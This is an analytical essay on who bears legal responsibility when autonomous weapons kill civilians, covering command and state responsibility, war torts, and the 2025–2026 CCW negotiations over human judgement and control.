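Most national legal systems can treat a failure to act as equivalent to an act when the person had a duty to prevent the harm. Protocol I requires states to punish its most serious violations when they result from such a failure. The Rome Statute has no general rule of this kind. Its drafters deleted one, and scholars disagree about the consequences.

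The operator must also have been able to stop the attack. She is probably not guilty if she had only two seconds or if jamming had cut her link, but she might be if she recognised the bus and watched for a minute. Bo expects prosecutions to focus more on failures to stop an attack as operators become supervisors.

Armies have another bad reason to do without recall links, because no one is guilty of failing to stop a weapon that could not be recalled. A prosecutor would instead have to show that, at launch, the commander knew how dangerous it was to send that weapon to that place without a link.

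### When the subordinate is a machine

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is liable for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Some lawyers hope to close the gap in responsibility by treating the weapon as her subordinate. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Gerald Mako first writes that the doctrine fails for autonomous weapons because it was meant for human hierarchies. Later he calls it a key mechanism for holding commanders accountable, and would apply it to a commander who should have known that her weapon was likely to misidentify civilians.

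His first position is better. A superior is held responsible for a crime that someone else committed, and the legal research project Rethinking SLIC notes that a robot unable to form intent may not have committed one. A commander also cannot punish a munition.

Mako's second position would also lower the standard of guilt, because "should have known" is close to negligence. Courts can apply that standard to a commander who has authority over people, because part of her job is to find out what they are doing. But when she launches a weapon herself, she is the attacker, and a prosecutor has to prove a more culpable state of mind. It is rather odd that a commander can be guilty for carelessly failing to notice that her soldiers were killing civilians, but not for carelessly choosing a weapon that killed civilians.

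States could remove this difference by making negligent attacks a war crime. Crootof opposes stretching criminal law this way and warns that the legal fixes suggested so far could undermine the rules they are meant to support. An army can discipline a careless officer without treating her as a war criminal. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which Schmitt cites, already requires people who authorise or operate them to use "appropriate care".

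Command responsibility works normally when a human subordinate commits a crime with the weapon. If a lieutenant launches it at a village to kill the people there, his commander must stop him or see that he is punished. Schmitt describes this kind of case. In the bus case, however, no subordinate has committed a crime.

### Accidents with ordinary weapons

According to Bo, Heller responds to the gap by arguing that wars have always produced civilian deaths for which nobody is guilty. A normally reliable cruise missile may malfunction, or a soldier may fire at a vehicle he mistakes for an enemy tank. Heller thinks the gap matters only if autonomous weapons make it larger, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

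The size of the gap depends on how many strikes are carried out and how often recklessness can be proved, as well as on accuracy. Suppose that pilots carry out 1,000 strikes and hit the wrong target in 20, and that in half of those cases a prosecutor can prove that somebody was reckless. Nobody can be held responsible for the other ten. Now suppose that autonomous weapons make only ten mistakes in 1,000 strikes, but a prosecutor can prove recklessness in just one of them. That leaves nine mistakes for which nobody can be held responsible, so the gap is slightly smaller, and half as many strikes have gone wrong. But if the new weapons are cheap enough for the army to carry out 3,000 strikes, then at the same rates there are 30 mistakes, and nobody can be held responsible for 27 of them.

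Critics have reasons to expect more accidents, or worse ones. Gaeta cites Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that machines which learn from their surroundings will inevitably make mistakes while learning, and Paul Scharre, who warns that identical weapons are likely to share the same software flaw. A bad update could make a whole fleet misidentify a bus on the same day, a mistake that a tired pilot might make alone. Bo adds that human and machine errors can cause one another. These arguments are plausible but hard to test because good error statistics are lacking.

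Bo's more basic objection is that the existing gap in responsibility is itself unsatisfactory. She cites work by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on ordinary air strikes, where the analyst blames the commander's demands, the commander blames the intelligence, and everyone feels innocent. Autonomous weapons add programmers, testers and people who label training data, each of whom can say, often truthfully, that someone else made the decisive mistake.

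A court might also blame the nearest person. Bo cites studies of aviation accidents in which people still held pilots responsible after automated systems had taken over much of the flying. A court in the United States convicted the driver of a Tesla that ran a red light on Autopilot in 2019, killing two people. Gaeta thinks the automation made little difference to the driver's guilt, because he was supposed to be watching the road. But the commander who launched the munition could not watch for the bus, so convicting her would hold someone responsible but fail the "fair" half of Human Rights Watch's test.

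### The state's responsibility

A state can be responsible for the attack even if no person is guilty of a crime. State responsibility requires conduct that is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. Under the rules drafted by the UN's International Law Commission, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the state's own. Article 91 of Protocol I also makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and requires it to pay compensation "if the case demands".

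According to Gaeta, Bérénice Boutin argues that attribution needs a causal link between a human's conduct and the violation, and that the decision to deploy a weapon nobody can stop after launch is too weakly linked to what the weapon does. Boutin would instead attribute the weapon's behaviour to the state by treating the weapon as acting under the state's direction and control. Mako similarly writes that unpredictable actions are difficult to attribute to a state.

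Gaeta's reply is convincing. The International Law Commission deliberately left causation out of its rules on attribution, which depend only on whether the people who acted were performing a function of the state. Soldiers who launch a munition in a war are plainly doing so. Gaeta also finds Boutin inconsistent, because Boutin accepts that the decision to deploy is enough for attribution when an operator could in theory have stopped the weapon. That decision should then be enough for an unsupervised weapon too.

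It is less certain that the strike on the bus broke any obligation. Some lawyers think the rules on targeting implicitly allow honest and reasonable mistakes. If they are right, the commander did what the law required, the state did nothing wrong, and the passengers' families have no legal claim to compensation. Gaeta, however, thinks an attack that strikes civilians can violate the prohibition even if the mistake was reasonable. In that case, the state owes the families reparation although no individual is guilty.

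Winning that argument might not get the families any money. Mako points out that states are often immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts, and that the weapon's design and training data may be secret. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Hathaway and Squires, 2026) says that civilians often receive no compensation even when a state has acted unlawfully. Gaeta worries that states will make matters worse by blaming software that nobody can explain. Attribution to the state removes that excuse, but someone still has to prove what happened to the bus.

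### War torts

Crootof's proposal would give the families a claim without requiring them to prove a crime. A tort is a civil wrong, such as injuring someone by careless driving, for which the wrongdoer pays compensation rather than going to prison. Crootof argues that criminal law is unsuited to unintended harm and that tort law exists to deal with it. Modern tort law developed when the machines of the Industrial Revolution were injuring people, and Crootof thinks autonomous weapons could similarly lead states to recognise international "war torts".

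*War Torts* argues that states should be strictly liable, meaning they would pay even if nobody had been careless. The families of the bus passengers would have to show that the state's weapon killed them, but not what the commander knew or why the software failed. Since the state would pay for every mistake, it would also have a financial reason to test its weapons properly.

If only autonomous weapons carried this liability, states could have an incentive to use weapons that harm more civilians. Suppose a commander can attack a tank with artillery and expect one civilian death, or with an autonomous munition and expect 0.4. The rules on precautions would favour the munition, but only the munition could leave the state owing compensation. A wider rule avoids this problem. Crootof (2022), in *War Torts*, a later article with the same main title, notes that nobody is liable for lawful but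 unintended harm in war, whatever the weapon, and proposes that states pay for civilian harm from lawful acts as well as unlawful ones.

The wider rule would be fairer to victims, who hardly care whether a person or a program chose the target. It would also be far more expensive, and so harder for states to accept. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) discusses what would count as sufficient harm, which defences a state could use and what remedies victims would get. Rich states might also treat compensation as a fee for killing civilians. Crootof wants war torts to complement criminal law and state responsibility, so payment would not protect a commander who had acted recklessly or a government that had broken the law.

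### How much responsibility is left without control

Schmitt was right that a person can be responsible for an engagement she did not control. She is responsible for the decision to launch and for the risks she knew about when she made it. This can include using the weapon in a crowded town, ignoring a known fault or skipping the surveillance that would have revealed the traffic, though not all of these would be war crimes. She is not responsible for hitting a bus that nobody could reasonably have expected. Only the state could realistically be held responsible for that, and under present law even the state may owe nothing.

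More detailed rules on what must happen before a launch would make it easier to establish who is responsible. At present, a prosecutor has to prove what the commander thought about the danger to civilians. If the law set a maximum search area or required a particular test, an investigator could check whether the commander had complied, and an army could punish her for a breach even if the weapon had harmed no one. Even with such rules, some accidents would have no culprit. Requiring that a human always be guilty when a weapon kills civilians would rule out autonomous weapons, but it would also rule out most others.

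## What states accept and what they are negotiating

A treaty could turn compulsory tests or limits on search areas into law. States have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it regulates, such as blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. In November 2026 they told a group of government experts to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, but put off deciding whether it would be binding. Nothing they have agreed so far requires a person to decide on each engagement.

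### The American standard

US Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to choose each particular target. The Congressional Research Service explains this judgement as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of the weapon. A commander who sends a munition to hunt for radar vehicles makes all of these decisions before launch.

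The word "appropriate" allows the requirement to vary with the weapon, the mission and the surroundings. Mako and Al-Thani, in a Lieber Institute analysis, give the example of a counter-drone system under heavy attack, which may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition in a city. They also write that commanders and operators must be able to intervene and override the weapon when necessary. That claim is hard to reconcile with the directive, which defines autonomous weapons to include ones that nobody supervises and sets out a procedure for approving them. The directive permits advance control, though senior officials may demand more for a particular weapon.

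The standard does not seem to have changed in 2026. In May, Mako and Al-Thani still described the 2023 directive as the foundation of American policy. A Senate committee approved rules on autonomous weapons in mid-2026, but this does not make them law.

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, showed how much the standard depends on the Pentagon's own choices. According to the Lieber Institute analysis, the Pentagon resisted extra contractual restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and insisted on access for "any lawful use". That phrase includes attacks without a human decision on each target, if the law allows them. The Pentagon's later agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy requirements for human control. The Pentagon can revise its own policy, but it would need the company's consent to change a restriction in a contract.

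### The expert group's draft

The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked in Geneva from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December, states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. Control is therefore a means of complying with the law, and how much control the law requires depends on the context.

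The draft does not define the phrase, but it lists measures that states "should" take to put it into practice. The commander of the radar hunter could carry out nearly all of them before launch. A human must assess the legal obligations, especially those concerning the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The people responsible must be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". That last limit would make little sense if a person had to approve every engagement.

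Two other measures fit advance control. The weapon must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, for example by learning during the flight, so that it still applies the criteria the commander approved in advance. States should also ensure that the weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "and/or" means that a timer could be enough, and the munition would not need a recall link.

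The draft's description of an autonomous weapon covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human has set the target parameters. Requiring a person to choose every target would prohibit autonomous use of these weapons. The draft instead sets conditions for using them, which implies that it allows some attacks in which no human chose the particular target.

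In 2025 the chair had openly asked whether the phrase acknowledges that humans can sometimes exercise control "in a more indirect manner", for instance before the weapon selects a target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces this question among the points for discussion. By June 2026, according to Sari, the draft stated that the phrase did not imply constant direct control.

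### Good faith, care and the order of the words

In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute analysis. The delegation argued that existing law already requires human judgement on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that no fixed standard would suit every weapon and mission.

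The American phrase describes how a person acts, whereas "control" describes her power over the weapon or its effects. Suppose a commander honestly and carefully concludes that a search area is free of civilians, then launches a munition whose movements she cannot limit. She might meet a test of good faith and care, at least if she had reason to trust her information, but she would find it much harder to show that she had controlled the munition's effects. Both phrases, however, allow her to meet every requirement before launch, so the two sides were closer on that question than their dispute over wording suggests.

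At the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September, the chair suggested reversing the phrase to "control and human judgement". Delegates debated the consequences for much of an afternoon, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. Israel welcomed the change, saying that the old order encouraged people to read the phrase as ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. It argued that humans might exercise judgement through design, settings, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon, without supervising every stage. Schmitt and Thurnher made a very similar argument in 2013.

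Britain also preferred the new order. It said the judgement has to be human, but an attack may also need controls other than human mechanisms. A programmed boundary, for instance, limits a munition that no person is steering. Portugal had insisted that control must be inherently human. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

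The new paragraph also said that humans could exercise control "directly or indirectly". Canada explicitly accepted control in advance, explaining that the necessary action might come before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances. Bangladesh, which wanted a treaty, worried that "indirectly" could reduce human involvement to something "merely remote or procedural". It asked that judgement remain meaningful in relation to the circumstances in which force is applied, but did not ask for a separate decision on each target.

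The strictest wording in the debate would have required humans to remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this seemed to imply constant control, which contradicts autonomy and is impossible when a missile is seconds away. The objection is a little overstated, since a person can be able to stop a weapon without constantly controlling it. But the wording probably would have ruled out munitions with no communications link.

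The ICRC agreed with Switzerland, Ireland, France and others that the law does "not necessarily demand direct human control over a weapon system itself". In its view, existing law requires humans to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The ICRC also said that all the measures in the draft were necessary, though their details would vary. Its position allows for control in advance, but a commander who knows little about the circumstances will struggle to meet this requirement. The position also doesn't settle how many strikes one attack can include.

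### What the September report kept

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The chair presented it the following week at a preparatory meeting, which is transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He or she listed a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. Italy noted that humans exercise this control directly or indirectly. The United States praised the paragraphs that explain why control and human judgement are necessary. It had therefore accepted the word "control", in a text that allows control to be indirect.

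Most of the practical limits survived in some form. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news article, lists a responsible human chain of command, appropriate limits on the scale of the operation, target types, duration and area, and the ability to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. It does not mention a limit on the number of engagements. An earlier draft had dropped that limit, and the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt had tried to restore it. It would have helped with a weapon that attacks five vehicles in two towns, because a commander can know the size of an area without knowing how many strikes will occur there.

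The report also excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack decide on the specific target, or specific group of targets, and the timing. Just before the report was adopted, the chair explained, according to the United Nations transcript, that a "specific group of targets" means a group the attackers themselves have identified, such as a particular formation. A weapon still counts as autonomous if they give it only a class of target and it determines which objects to attack. The Pentagon makes the same distinction in its directive. The report therefore covers the radar hunter, and approving a type of vehicle does not count as choosing a specific vehicle.

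Other provisions disappeared in the last days. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph against states making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. France later named other missing subjects, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. The absence of those limits matters a good deal for advance control, because a commander's approval means little if the weapon can depart from what she approved.

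Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama complained that the report lacked some practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

| Wording | Source | Does it require control of each engagement? |
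|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | US directive | No |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Draft of December 2025 | Only if the context demands it |
| "Good faith human judgement and care" | US proposal, March 2026 | No |
| Capacity to give effect to judgement "throughout the operation of the system" | Wording debated in September 2026 | It requires a continuing ability to act, but not approval of each target |
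| Control and human judgement, exercised directly or indirectly | Report of September 2026 | No |
| Meaningful human control over every individual attack | Article 36's proposal of 2013 | It requires control of each attack, which may contain several engagements |

### What the ICRC and the states want next

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for two additions to the draft before the September session. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target description represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

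The other addition would limit the remaining weapons to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus is a military objective while it carries troops, but it may be full of civilians again by the time a weapon strikes it. A military radar is much less likely to stop being a military objective before the strike.

Under these rules, a munition could search for radar vehicles but not for soldiers in a forest or for a bridge that happened to be carrying supplies. These limits on target type would settle many hard cases without a general rule about when a human must decide. They seem sensible, since descriptions written in advance work best for military equipment and worst for people. They would not protect a family living next to the radar, so the commander would still need to limit where and when the munition operates, and often to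 supervise it.

According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It called human control an important element in complying with humanitarian law, but wanted states to choose its "specific forms and methods". Russia accepts the phrase "human control" more readily than the United States does, but its position would let a government decide for itself that programming is enough.

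China welcomed the report, supported the continued development of rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. In that statement, China did not take a side on when a human must decide. India wanted more time for deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology.

On the other side, Austria said that humans must always remain in control and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. South Africa also wanted negotiations. Panama wanted a protocol with specific prohibitions and regulations, and Switzerland was open to combining binding and non-binding rules. A state can want a treaty without wanting a human to decide on every target. Switzerland, for example, supports a binding instrument but, according to the ICRC, accepts that existing law doesn't necessarily require direct control of the weapon.

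### The mandate of November 2026

States brought very different plans to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ran in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. In a paper of 4 November, the United States argued that a non-binding instrument would be easier to update and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. It said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama replied on 13 November with a proposal to negotiate a protocol within a year.

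日本時事新聞 compares the proposals with the decision in the adopted final document:

| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six other states | New protocol | Draft to the 2027 meeting of states | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | New protocol | Draft to the 2028 meeting of states | 15 a year |
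| Adopted decision | Instrument whose nature is left open | Report to the 2028 meeting of states | 10 a year |

Under the adopted text, which does not use the word "negotiate", the expert group must produce an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its nature. The instrument must set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to lethal autonomous weapons, and how to implement them. The group must consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states comply with it, and whether the law needs codifying and developing. It will then recommend a legal form, including whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol.

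This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which only required the group to formulate elements of an instrument. The conference also endorsed the elements agreed in September, so the drafters start with a text that allows indirect control. They will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and for another ten days in 2028. Because the group must agree by consensus, any state can block a recommendation for a binding protocol.

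JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on treaty negotiations to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs the technology. The conference's final document does not name the objectors or give their reasons, but it records that the states could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure.

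The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and campaigners said the decision would delay a ban on weapons that target people. The ministry is right that the experts now have to write an instrument rather than list what it might contain. But a state that opposes a treaty gave up little by agreeing, since it can raise the same objection in 2028.

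The objectors are a minority. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. JURIST describes the 98 as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. In October, a General Assembly committee had voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's members to move to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. Far more states voted in favour than the campaign counted, probably in part because a state can favour negotiating an instrument without wanting it to be binding.

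A protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that joined it. If the main military powers stayed out, only existing law would apply to them. The protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995 before anyone had used such weapons in war, had 111 parties in May 2026.

### What practice proves about existing law

States can create customary law through general practice that they accept as legally required. Their practice with autonomous weapons is evidence against a general duty for a human to decide on each engagement. Navies and armies have long used defences that select and fire at incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, and the Harpy loitering munition finds radars by their emissions. If the law required a human decision on every target, many of these uses would be unlawful, but states have not treated them as unlawful.

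That practice mostly concerns missiles, rockets and radars, and provides little evidence about whether a commander may send an unsupervised weapon to look for people in a town. The reported attack near Chasiv Yar, even if it took place, doesn't provide that evidence either. Ukraine officially denies fielding such weapons, so it is not asserting a legal right to use them. The denial doesn't prove that Ukraine considers them unlawful, because it may have political or technical reasons.

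Statements in Geneva are better evidence of what governments think the law requires, but governments were careful to limit their effect. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey accepted the September report on the understanding that its references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Turkey added that the word "must" in the report reflects only obligations each state already has, and that accepting the report did not make those obligations customary law. Portugal likewise said the group was neither codifying nor developing law.

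A critic can still use the report, because every state that joined the consensus accepted that control and human judgement are needed to comply with the law. That makes it harder for any of them to defend an attack in which nobody exercised either. The report is much weaker evidence about Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. An agreement on how to interpret a treaty normally has to come from its parties, and the United States and Turkey are not parties to the Protocol. The report also accepts indirect control, so it can't show that Article 57 requires a human decision at the moment of each strike.

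The votes for negotiations are weak evidence of what existing law requires, because some governments want a treaty to clarify rules they think already apply, while others want prohibitions that do not yet exist. The ICRC describes the specific prohibitions and restrictions it seeks as "additional and complementary to existing IHL", so its proposed ban on targeting people with autonomous weapons is hard to present as settled law. American opposition does not show that existing law requires no human judgement, because the United States says the law already requires it where it matters.

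If enough states refused to use autonomous weapons against people because they believed the law forbade it, a customary rule might form without a treaty. But a state that persistently objects while the rule is forming is generally not bound by it, and the United States and Israel have already objected on record to wording that suggests continuous human control.
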